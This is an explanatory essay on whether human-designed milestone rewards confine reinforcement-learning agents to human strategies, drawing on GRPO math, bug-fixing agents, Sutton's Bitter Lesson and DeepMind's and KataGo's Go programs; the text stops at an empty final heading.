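# Do human-designed milestones limit AI agents to human strategies?

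## What milestone rewards are and how they might limit an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numbers called rewards, and a training procedure makes well-rewarded behavior more likely. Researchers have used it to train agents to play board games and video games, control robots and, more recently, do long computer tasks such as repairing software. On a long task, the agent may succeed so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for intermediate goals, or milestones, which they tend to choose by thinking about how a person would do the task. Critics suspect that this limits the agent to human strategies.

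### A bug-fixing agent

An agent might have to fix a bug in a software project. The agent is a language model with tools to search the project, open and edit files, and run commands. The project comes with tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. Some of them fail because of the bug, and the agent has to change the code so that those tests pass and the others keep passing.

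The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far, and training adjusts those probabilities. A trajectory is one complete attempt, from the first command to the submitted fix. In software work it typically contains tens or hundreds of actions, according to *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training software agents.

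An outcome reward depends only on how the attempt ends. For example, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses a reward of +1 if all tests pass after the agent's patch (its set of changes to the code) is applied, and −1 otherwise. Many other schemes, including the examples below, use 1 and 0.

Designers could add milestone rewards, such as 0.1 for reproducing the bug (making the failure happen on demand), 0.1 for opening the file at fault and 0.1 for writing a patch, alongside a reward of 1 for passing the tests. These milestones follow ordinary practice. *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field and found that bug-fixing agents commonly go through localization, reproduction, editing and validation, much as a human programmer would. Real training schemes reward similar steps. In *Orchard* (2026), a language model grades each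 attempt against a rubric, and 18% of the grade depends on whether the agent's own tests show the bug before the fix and check for it again afterwards. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) uses a stricter definition of reproduction when training a model to write tests, requiring the test to fail on the buggy code and pass once the correct fix is in.

### How rewards change the policy

Most of the language-model agents in this debate learn by policy-gradient training. The agent makes a batch of attempts, and the training procedure then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, write the direction of the update as

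$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the policy's probability of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $A_t$ is the advantage, which is how much better or worse than expected the outcome was. Training makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

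The methods differ mainly in where they get $A_t$. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares the agent with itself. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and scores attempt $i$, with total reward $r_i$, as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Say the agent tries the bug eight times and two attempts pass the tests. With rewards of 1 and 0 the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two successes score about +1.73 and the six failures about −0.58. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's score. A pointless detour in a successful attempt therefore becomes more likely along with the edit that fixed the bug. (GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, and it usually penalizes drift away from the starting model.)

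If all eight attempts fail, they all earn the same reward, so every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. For this reason, the *Kimi-Dev* team initially dropped any task on which 16 attempts had produced no success. Some of those failed attempts may have come close to succeeding. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on household chores in a text-based game. In 39% of its attempts, the agent completed at least one subgoal but still earned zero, the same reward as for attempts that completed none.

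Milestone rewards break the tie. Suppose four of the eight failed attempts reproduced the bug and earned 0.1 each. The mean and standard deviation are now both 0.05, so those four score +1 and the others −1, and the policy moves toward reproducing bugs. A reward of 0.01 would have given the same scores, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Until some attempt in the group succeeds, a milestone reward that the designer meant as a gentle hint therefore affects training as strongly as a large one would. Other designs avoid this. Cui and colleagues, for instance, compute the outcome score separately and then add a small, weighted milestone term.

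### The two positions

One argument that milestones limit agents draws on "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, and on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games. On this view, a milestone is a human prior, an assumption about how the task is done. Training on milestones makes the agent good at the human method, and the agent gets less reward for a better method that skips them.

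The opposing argument is that milestones help agents that almost never succeed. If all of an agent's attempts fail, outcome rewards give it no way to tell good actions from bad ones, so it doesn't learn any useful strategy, human or otherwise. Milestones give it something to learn from until it can reach the goal.

These positions are compatible, at least in principle. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) shows both problems in a single diagram. Outcome rewards introduce no bias, but successes become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. Rewarding every intermediate point biases the agent whenever the points are poor guides. How poor they are depends a good deal on what sort of milestone the designer picks.

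### A step, a gate or a grade

Some milestones reward steps in one particular method, and the clearest example is opening a specific file. Cui and colleagues give an agent partial credit when a relevant file appears in its search results and full credit when it reads the file. Their list of relevant files can come from the human fix, so an agent that fixes the same bug by editing a different file earns nothing from this part of the reward. The grading rubric in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also assesses method. It treats editing a file without viewing it first as usually a bad sign, which is sensible advice for a person and probably for most agents.

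Reproducing the bug with a test looks more like a necessity, and yet agents do without it. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, compared six models on the same 500 bug reports. GPT-5.2 wrote test files on 2.4% of them and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Those are different models, so the gap doesn't show that tests hurt. A better comparison came from changing the instructions: when the team asked four of the models to write more test files, or fewer, the number of solved tasks moved by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. (The count covers only files with test-like names, so an agent that reproduced a bug with a one-line command would go unnoticed.)

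On the other hand, Li and colleagues gave agents five kinds of correct information about a bug, one at a time, and a correct reproduction test helped most. These were the same tests the benchmark uses for grading, so the agents could see in advance how their fixes would be judged. Even if a reproduction test is very useful, an agent may still be able to fix a bug without one.

A milestone can also be a gate, a state that every route must pass through. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011), a paper on automated planning, defines a landmark as a fact that is true at some point in every valid solution. If block D sits on block C, and C has to end up somewhere else, then "nothing is on top of C" is a landmark. For the bug-fixing agent, "the code differs from the original" is a landmark, but "the agent has read the faulty file" probably isn't, since new code elsewhere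 can sometimes correct the faulty code's output.

Requiring a true gate rules out no solution. The trouble is knowing that you have one. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory; no known method does it quickly in general. A designer who can't check will go by experience, and experience is a record of the routes that people have taken. Even approximately correct landmarks had a price in their experiments. Steering planning programs from landmark to landmark made them faster, sometimes dramatically, but usually gave slightly longer plans. (The steering also used orderings that were merely sensible, so the gates may not be to blame.)

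Other milestones are based on the final result. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks modeled on machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. An agent received 0.3 for a valid submission, another 0.1 for beating the median score, then another 0.2 for reaching bronze level, 0.2 for silver and 0.1 for gold. The remaining 0.1 was for formatting its reasoning correctly. The agent could use any method to reach these scores. However, an agent that barely reaches gold level receives the same reward as one that goes far beyond it, so the reward doesn't encourage improvement past that point.

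The natural way to grade a bug fix is by the share of failing tests that now pass. Cui and colleagues do this too, with a deduction if the agent breaks something that used to work, so making three of four failing tests pass and breaking nothing earns 0.75 before weighting. They add this grade to a reward for a route step, which is reading the files that a human changed. Asking whether "milestone rewards" limit the agent doesn't distinguish between the two.

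### What it would mean to cap an agent

The word "cap" is also ambiguous. People who say milestones cap an agent at human strategies may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the others.

They may mean that milestone rewards make a human-like strategy the highest-scoring one. Suppose the usual debugging routine earns all three milestone rewards and passes the tests 80% of the time, for an average of 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. An odder strategy wraps the faulty component in new code that corrects its output, without ever reproducing the bug or opening the faulty file. It passes 90% of the time but earns only the milestone reward for writing a patch, so it averages 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0. An agent that learns perfectly would choose the wrapper if only outcomes were rewarded, but with the milestones added it will settle on the routine. More training won't help, because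 the routine already earns more reward on average.

Or they may mean that the strategy with the highest reward is unchanged but learning never finds it. If each milestone reward is cut to 0.01, the wrapper again earns more, at 0.91 against 0.83. But training can only reinforce what the agent actually tries. If the policy produces the wrapper once in ten thousand attempts and is regularly rewarded for reproducing bugs, the wrapper's probability may fall to almost zero before the agent ever tries it. This is a problem with exploration, which is how the agent comes to try actions whose results it doesn't yet know, and correcting the rewards alone may not fix it. Outcome rewards can fail in the same way, by reinforcing whichever strategy happened to succeed first.

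The third possible meaning is that the agent performs at human level or below. This is about how well the agent does, and an agent can outperform people while using their methods. An electronic calculator adds digit by digit and carries, much as schoolchildren learn to, but it is faster than any person. Similarly, an agent could follow the textbook debugging routine exactly and outdo every programmer by making fewer mistakes. If a programmer has a 5% chance of error at each of four stages, they complete all four without error 81% of the time. An agent with a 1% chance of error at each stage does so 96% of the time.

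The reverse also happens in Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. When KataGo played without looking ahead, one program won 99.9% of its games by getting it to end the game too early, which the researchers call a "bizarre strategy". Another won more than 95% of its games by getting KataGo to lose a large ring of stones, even when KataGo looked far enough ahead to outplay any human. Neither program plays like a human, and amateurs beat both.

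KataGo's designers gave it some human knowledge, such as an input that marks stones open to a standard capturing sequence, and it still plays far above human level. So that knowledge did not limit it to human performance. But we can't tell from its win rate whether a person would have thought of its moves.

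## The bitter lesson and what the Go programs show

The case against human-designed milestones relies heavily on "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by Rich Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning. The essay is only about a thousand words long and never mentions milestone rewards, so citing it against them extends its argument.

### Sutton's argument

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern that recurred in several fields over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps in the short term and which they enjoy doing. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge "even inhibits further progress". The breakthrough then comes from applying much more computing power to two general methods, search (working through many possible continuations before acting) and learning.

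Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers need human knowledge to make up for what their current computers can't do. Within a few years, computers are fast enough to do without it, and the knowledge has become a burden because it complicates the program and took time that could have gone into methods that scale. Sutton grants that the two approaches needn't conflict in principle, but he thinks they usually do in practice.

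The examples in "The Bitter Lesson" come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess researchers spent years encoding human understanding of the game before IBM's Deep Blue used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Vision researchers wrote programs to look for edges and other shapes, and later abandoned them for neural networks that learn their own features.

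All of this is knowledge inside the program, such as how it represents an image or judges a chess position. In chess and Go, the goal was to win the game both before and after the method changed. So this history includes no case in which researchers removed a milestone reward and got a better agent.

The bitter lesson also concerns research programs more than individual agents. A line of research can level off because the researchers run out of ideas or time, which tells us little about what one trained agent could discover.

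Still, there is good reason to think the argument applies to rewards, perhaps even more strongly, because learning can overwrite knowledge inside an agent but doesn't change the reward. Suppose a bug-fixing agent starts out with a habit of reproducing every bug, and the habit wastes time. Training on the outcome reward can gradually remove the habit, but if the designer also rewards reproduction, training will maintain it for as long as that reward remains.

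However, a milestone reward leaves the agent free to work out how to reach the milestone, and extra computation still helps it do so. Sutton criticized the old chess programs for using human knowledge in place of search and learning, whereas a milestone can provide a reward for the agent to learn from.

### The textbook's chess warning

Sutton did address rewards directly in the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, which he wrote with Andrew Barto. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they advise designers to use rewards to specify what they want, not how to get it. Their example is a chess program, which should earn +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, including taking pieces and controlling the center. A program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when that loses the game.

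This is a different failure from the one in the title question. A program that grabs pieces and loses isn't limited to human strategies, since no competent person plays like that. It has found a way to collect the bonus that its designer didn't foresee. Both failures have the same source, though: the extra reward has changed which behavior earns the most. (The chess program is a thought experiment, and Sutton and Barto report no trial of it.)

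In a footnote, Sutton and Barto suggest that designers put their knowledge into the agent's initial policy or its initial value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. A designer could give the bug-fixing agent examples of good debugging before reinforcement learning begins and then reward it only for passing the tests. The agent would start with the human routine but could depart from it.

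### Judging actions before their consequences

David Silver, who led AlphaGo at Google's DeepMind, later made a broader version of the argument with Sutton in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They object to rewards based on human "prejudgement", where a person rates an action without seeing its consequences. They expect such rewards to limit the agent's performance, because it can't discover a strategy whose value the rater fails to see. They recommend "grounded" rewards, which measure effects in the world, such as a student's exam results or the strength of a new material.

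Some milestones depend on a judgement of the method made in advance, as when a language model lowers an agent's score for editing a file it hasn't viewed. Others measure an effect, such as the share of failing tests that now pass. A bonus for opening a particular file is harder to classify. A computer can record the event without anyone's opinion, but a person decided beforehand that it deserved a reward, so the bonus has the weakness that Silver and Sutton describe.

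Silver and Sutton's position also leaves more room for human choices than the word "grounded" suggests. In one example, a user asks for help getting fitter, and the system builds a reward from heart rate, sleep and step count. A person or program has to pick those measures and may choose poorly, since people can become fitter without walking more. Silver and Sutton propose to correct bad choices by adjusting the reward as users report how satisfied they are.

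"Welcome to the Era of Experience" offers little direct evidence for its claim that relying on human judgment puts a ceiling on an agent's performance. One of its main examples, DeepMind's theorem-proving program AlphaProof, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated around 100 million more by reinforcement learning. The paper also cites DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely on outcome rewards. AlphaProof suggests that an agent can start from human work and go well beyond it, as long as something other than a person's opinion checks the results.

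The motive here is partly scientific. According to Physics World, Silver argued at a conference in Heidelberg that giving an AI human knowledge leaves open the deepest question, which is how it could learn to solve problems for itself. For someone who just wants working software, a milestone is bad only if it leads to worse software.

### Subgoals that the agent chooses

Sutton does want agents to have intermediate goals. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he described his proposed design, OaK, which is short for "options and knowledge". An option is a course of action that may last for many steps, such as walking to a door. The agent picks out features of its surroundings and sets itself a sub-problem for each one. It then learns an option that solves each sub-problem and learns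 to predict what will happen if it uses that option. Sutton compared this to a baby trying out one toy after another.

So he objects to people choosing the subgoals in advance. "We have to create our own sub-problems," he told the audience. He also admitted that he has no large-scale example, because OaK needs neural networks that can keep learning without losing what they learned before, and nobody can yet build those reliably. In July 2026 he left the AI company Keen to found a lab that will work on agents of this kind, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026).

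In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital interview about the new lab, Sutton sounded milder than many people who quote him. "There's nothing wrong with prior knowledge," he said. He called built-in and learned knowledge natural friends that researchers have turned into enemies. Asked about the Go programs that learned without human games, he said they had made him feel vindicated but that it could have gone either way. He regards large language models as both an example of the bitter lesson and a counterexample, because they improved by using huge amounts of computation but depend on human text, which he expects to hold them back eventually.

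### Replies to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that researchers have moved the human work elsewhere and stopped counting it. The networks that took over computer vision, for instance, can recognize an object wherever it appears in the picture because people designed their structure to allow it. People also design the training procedure and, when a network lacks some ability, assemble the data to teach it.

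Despite AlphaGo Zero's reputation for learning from nothing, its designers gave it the rules of Go, a scoring system, a network shaped to fit the board's grid, and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. They also borrowed the type of network from image recognition and tuned the search settings.

But Brooks's point doesn't make all human priors equally safe. Rewarding a program for capturing stones might steer it away from a winning strategy, whereas telling it that Go is the same game when the board is rotated can't. A reader who replied to Brooks said the aim is to encode knowledge so that it excludes wrong solutions and keeps all the right ones, but added that how to do this is far from obvious. For milestones, this aim means rewarding only true gates.

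The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen disputed Sutton's account of the history. Deep Blue, Sutton's first example of raw computation beating human knowledge, combined the two. It searched about 200 million positions per second, but it judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One feature, which concerned rooks stuck behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

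Nielsen also complains that Sutton's claim is about what works "ultimately", with no date given. He guesses, and admits he has no evidence, that DeepMind's later approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Milestones raise the same problem of timing. With enough computation, an agent may do better without them, but that doesn't help a team whose agent fails every attempt this year.

In a 2026 essay on the website Econlib, an economist accepts that scaling works but argues that human insight has shifted toward shaping and steering the systems that learn. The economist's example of skilled human work is designing loss functions, the formulas that training is meant to minimize. Rewards play much the same role in reinforcement learning. If human knowledge is now going into the design of rewards, that is where Sutton and Barto were most worried about having it.

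### How DeepMind trained its Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. DeepMind built several programs to play it, including AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compare in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

AlphaGo Lee beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by reinforcement learning. A second network, the value network, learned to predict the winner from a position. During a game the program used both networks in a tree search, which examines sequences of likely moves and replies. It also judged positions by rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end. The networks received human-designed features as well as the positions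 of the stones.

AlphaGo Zero started with random numbers in its network and never saw a human game. It learned by self-play, meaning that it played against itself. One network produced both the move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a prediction $v$ of who would win. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of the search, guided by the network, and this gave a second set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, that usually favored much stronger moves than $\mathbf{p}$ did. After the game, training adjusted the network to reduce

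$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win, and −1 if they lost. The first term makes the network better at predicting the winner. The second moves its probabilities toward the ones that came out of the search, so that next time the search starts from a better guess. The third keeps the network's adjustable numbers, $\theta$, from growing too large.

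AlphaGo Zero's only reward is the game result $z$, but it still gets a separate training signal for every move because its search compares that move with the alternatives. The language-model agents trained with GRPO get much less detailed feedback, since every action in an attempt receives the same score. AlphaGo Zero can search this way because the rules of Go determine exactly what position each move leads to, while software projects and websites are rarely so easy to simulate.

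The designers also made sure that the program tried unusual moves. At the start of each search, they mixed random noise into the network's probabilities, with a weight of 25%, so that the search might try even moves to which the network gave very low probabilities. The search could still reject those it found to be bad.

AlphaGo Master used the same kind of network, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human data, and it kept AlphaGo Lee's human-designed features and rollouts.

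| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero (final version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Human expert moves | Human data | Random numbers |
| Input | Stones and human-designed features | Stones and human-designed features | Stones only |
| Network | Separate policy and value networks | Joint network, size not stated | Joint network, 40 blocks of layers |
| Training time | Several months | Not stated | About 40 days |
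| Rollouts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward | Winning | Winning | Winning |
| Elo rating | 3,739 | 4,858 | 5,185 |

### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player with a 200-point lead should win about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master implies that it would win about 87%, and it won 89 games in a 100-game match.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run trained a 20-block network for three days. This network overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and, at the end of training, beat it by 100 games to 0. The second run trained a 40-block network, which beat AlphaGo Master.

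Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human players. It was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. This is a comparison with pure imitation, though. The network learned from amateur games and got no reinforcement learning afterwards, so its training could not correct the amateurs' habits that lost games.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered a lot of human Go and then stopped using some of it. It found several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals have worked out over generations. At one stage the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also play, but it later came to prefer a new variation.

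AlphaGo Zero also learned things in an unusual order. A ladder is a chase across the board in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. Someone setting milestones for Go would probably have put ladders near the top of the list. But after three hours, the program was chasing captures much as a human beginner does, and by 19 hours it had moved on to territory and influence. A permanent reward for captures would have encouraged it to keep playing like a beginner.

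Still, its moves were often like those of human players. When the researchers tested the networks on professional games, the 20-block network's top-ranked move matched the professional's 49.0% of the time, and the 40-block network's did so 51.3% of the time. The network trained to imitate people matched only slightly more often, at 54.3%.

### Did human knowledge hold the earlier programs back?

In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained its strength by saying that it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Applying this explanation to milestones is a further leap. All three programs were rewarded for winning, so none of the comparisons shows what happens when a designer adds or removes a milestone.

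AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 victory over AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence even about human knowledge, because so much else had changed. To isolate the effect of the network's design, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same AlphaGo Zero self-play games and gave each the same search. Switching to a residual network, in which layers add their output to their input to make deep networks easier to train, raised the rating by over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one raised it by around another 600.

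AlphaGo Zero's final rating is 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee's. The two gains would account for about 1,200 of those points, or 83%, if they carried over in full. They may not, because the test used different training data and a smaller network than the final version. Even so, attributing most of the gap to human games would be a mistake.

AlphaGo Master is a much better comparison because it shares AlphaGo Zero's newer design. It is rated only 327 points below AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Master started from human data, received human-designed features and used rollouts, any of which could have hurt it. The paper also doesn't give the size of its network or how long it trained, so AlphaGo Zero may have had a bigger network or more training. If instead AlphaGo Master had the advantage in training, its human knowledge hurt it by more than the 327-point gap.

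AlphaGo Master used human knowledge and still beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. Silver and Hassabis also credit AlphaGo with novel techniques in its matches against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, even though the versions that played those matches had learned from human games. At most, human knowledge kept AlphaGo Master from becoming quite as strong as AlphaGo Zero.

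This shouldn't reassure anyone who wants to use milestone rewards, however. AlphaGo Master learned its starting policy from human games and was then rewarded for winning, so training could remove any human habit that lost games. A milestone reward for such a habit would have kept reinforcing it. The result fits Sutton and Barto's advice to put prior knowledge in the initial policy, but it doesn't show what would have happened if DeepMind had put the same knowledge in the reward.

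Researchers could test whether human-designed milestones limit an agent to human strategies by training AlphaGo Zero twice from the same random start, adding a small reward for captures or for reading ladders in only one run. The AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't include such an experiment.

### Why self-play always produces wins

AlphaGo Zero also had an advantage over most agents because it never faced near-zero success, where successes are so rare that a batch of attempts usually contains none.

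Suppose that a beginner had to learn only by playing a fixed opponent rated $D$ points higher. The Elo formula gives the chance of winning a game as

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

With a gap of 2,000 points, the beginner wins about one game in 100,000. If it plays in groups of eight, about one group in 12,500 will contain a win. In every other group, all eight games are losses and get the same outcome reward, so the beginner has no better game to compare with a worse one.

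Against an equal opponent, $D$ is zero and the chance is one half. More than 99% of groups of eight will then contain both a win and a loss. In self-play the balance is exact, because each game has one winner and one loser. The 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's first run supplied 4.9 million examples of winning play, including some from the very beginning, when both sides were moving at random. (The rules that DeepMind used for scoring can pick a winner from any final position, however senseless.)

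The opponent improves along with the agent. While training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind regularly tested a new version of the network in 400 games against the best version so far. If the new version won more than 55% of them, it replaced the best one and played both sides in the next games. A 55% win rate is a lead of only about 35 Elo points, so AlphaGo Zero climbed thousands of points in small steps and always had an opponent it could beat.

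Milestones are supposed to give a weak agent something it can achieve. In Go, self-play does this without anyone having to decide what good play looks like. The Go programs are therefore a poor test of whether agents can manage without milestones, because they had a good substitute.

A bug-fixing agent has no opponent that improves along with it, as a Go program does in self-play, so a given bug doesn't get harder as the agent gets better. One response is to have the agent make its own tasks. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, the same model learns both to plant bugs and to repair them, so the difficulty can rise with its skill. But planted bugs may differ from the ones programmers make by accident, whereas self-play in Go produces real games of Go.

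Even in games, self-play doesn't always remove the need for human help. OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 and DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II both combined self-play with a good deal of human guidance. An agent that plays only itself may never meet some kinds of opponent, which probably helps explain KataGo's losses to programs that amateurs can beat.

### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

DeepMind next applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. The new program, AlphaZero, again learned by self-play from the rules alone. It didn't even use the rotations and reflections that AlphaGo Zero had used, since those don't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction.

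Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported AlphaZero's results in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play*. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won about 91% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program.

The chess result is relevant to Sutton and Barto's warning about rewarding captures. Stockfish at that time judged positions by human-designed rules, including values for the pieces. AlphaZero received no reward for captures and had to learn what a piece was worth from its effect on the result. So a strong chess program doesn't need a reward for winning material. Silver and Sutton add that AlphaZero found fundamentally new strategies, which changed how people play chess and Go.

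As a test of human knowledge, though, the match has the same weakness as AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo Lee. The two chess programs used different hardware and different kinds of search. Stockfish also used its human-designed rules to evaluate positions, and it never learned from a reward. AlphaZero does show that the method works beyond Go, in two games where people had spent decades refining programs by hand.

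### KataGo's extra lessons

KataGo also learns by self-play, but its creator, David Wu, put some knowledge of Go back in, as he described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). Some of that knowledge is in the network's input. For example, the input marks ladders, which AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn, so KataGo's network doesn't have to discover them.

The rest is in the training targets, which are what the network learns to predict. AlphaGo Zero's network predicts the winner and the search's choice of move. KataGo's must also predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board at the end. If a player loses by a small margin because it lost one corner, the ownership map shows where the loss happened, which the result alone does not.

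These additions made learning faster. Wu removed them one at a time in shorter training runs and estimated how much more computation KataGo would need to reach the same strength. It needed about 1.65 times as much without the ownership and score targets, and about 1.55 times as much without the Go-specific inputs. Wu estimated that these additions, together with several more general improvements, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 50 compared with similar programs. The experiments measured learning speed, so they can't rule out that the extra knowledge makes KataGo weaker in the very long run.

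KataGo's ownership target trains the network to predict who will hold each area of the board at the end of the game. Unlike a milestone reward for territory, it doesn't reward the agent for holding a corner, since correctly predicting that the opponent will hold it counts just as much. A milestone reward would favor holding the corner even in a game where giving it up was the way to win. KataGo still chooses its moves mainly by their chance of winning, with some weight on the final score. A person decided that the network should predict ownership, but the correct answers come from finished games.

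## When milestone rewards change which strategy is best

A milestone reward counts toward the total reward that training maximizes, unlike KataGo's ownership target. If the milestone reward is large enough, a worse strategy can earn more than a better one.

### When the bonus outweighs the better route

Suppose an agent can fix a certain kind of bug in two ways. The human route reaches three milestones, each worth 0.2, and then produces a working patch 60% of the time. A shortcut skips all three milestones but works 90% of the time. A working patch earns 1, so the average rewards are

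$$\text{human route: } 0.6 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.2 \qquad\qquad \text{shortcut: } 0.9$$

Training favors the human route, even though that route fails four times as often as the shortcut. The agent keeps the 0.6 in milestone rewards even when its patch doesn't work, so a failed attempt on the human route still earns two-thirds of the shortcut's average reward.

More generally, let $p_H$ and $p_S$ be the success rates of the human route and the shortcut, and let $B$ be the total bonus that only the human route collects. The human route earns more when $p_H + B > p_S$, which is to say when

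$$B > p_S - p_H$$

The gap here is 0.3, so three equal milestones mislead the agent once each is worth more than 0.1. If the reward for success were 10 instead of 1, that threshold would be 1.

The same inequality limits how much milestone rewards can lower the success rate. If the bonuses total 0.05, the strategy with the highest total reward succeeds at most five percentage points less often than the most successful strategy available. The designer usually can't work out whether a larger bonus would be safe, because that depends on the success rate of a shortcut nobody has thought of yet.

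GRPO doesn't rank strategies purely by their average reward, because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. Suppose four attempts in a group of eight take a human route that never works but earns a bonus of 0.01. The other four take a shortcut that works 5% of the time, so its average reward is five times as high. In 81% of such groups, nothing succeeds, and every human-route attempt scores +1 while every shortcut attempt scores −1. When one shortcut attempt succeeds, it scores about +2.6 and the three that failed score about −0.4 each, for an average of only +0.36. Over all groups, the shortcut attempts average about −0.74, so training moves the agent away from the better route. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation would avoid this.

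### Which milestones cause the bias

The bias is most likely when the milestone is a step in one particular method, because other methods may skip it. A true gate is safer, since every success collects the bonus. Two routes can then differ only in what their failed attempts collect. In the worst case, all attempts on the human route get through the gates, while the shortcut's failures get through none. The routes earn $p_H + B$ and $p_S + p_S B$, so the human route earns more when

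$$B > \frac{p_S - p_H}{1 - p_S}$$

At success rates of 60% and 90%, the total bonus would have to exceed 3, ten times the earlier threshold. But this protection almost vanishes when both routes usually fail, which is when agents most need milestones. At 1% and 2%, the threshold is 0.0102, hardly more than the 0.01 for ordinary steps.

A grade on the result, such as the share of failing tests that now pass, gives the same score whatever method the agent used. It can still favor a safe partial fix over a riskier complete one. Suppose four tests are failing. A small edit always makes three of them pass, while a rewrite makes all four pass 70% of the time and otherwise none. The edit scores 0.75 and the rewrite averages 0.70. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the edit would score zero and the rewrite would still average 0.70.

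Timing also matters because many training methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Milestones come before the outcome, so their rewards lose less value. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, both routes take 100 steps, and the milestones come at steps 10, 30 and 60. The outcome reward shrinks to 37% of its value, while the milestone rewards keep 90%, 74% and 55% of theirs. The milestones now begin to bias the agent toward the human route when each is worth 0.05, instead of 0.1. But discounting also favors faster routes. If the shortcut takes only 30 steps, it earns slightly more than the human route, 0.67 compared with 0.66, even when each milestone is worth 0.2.

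### The bicycle that rode in circles

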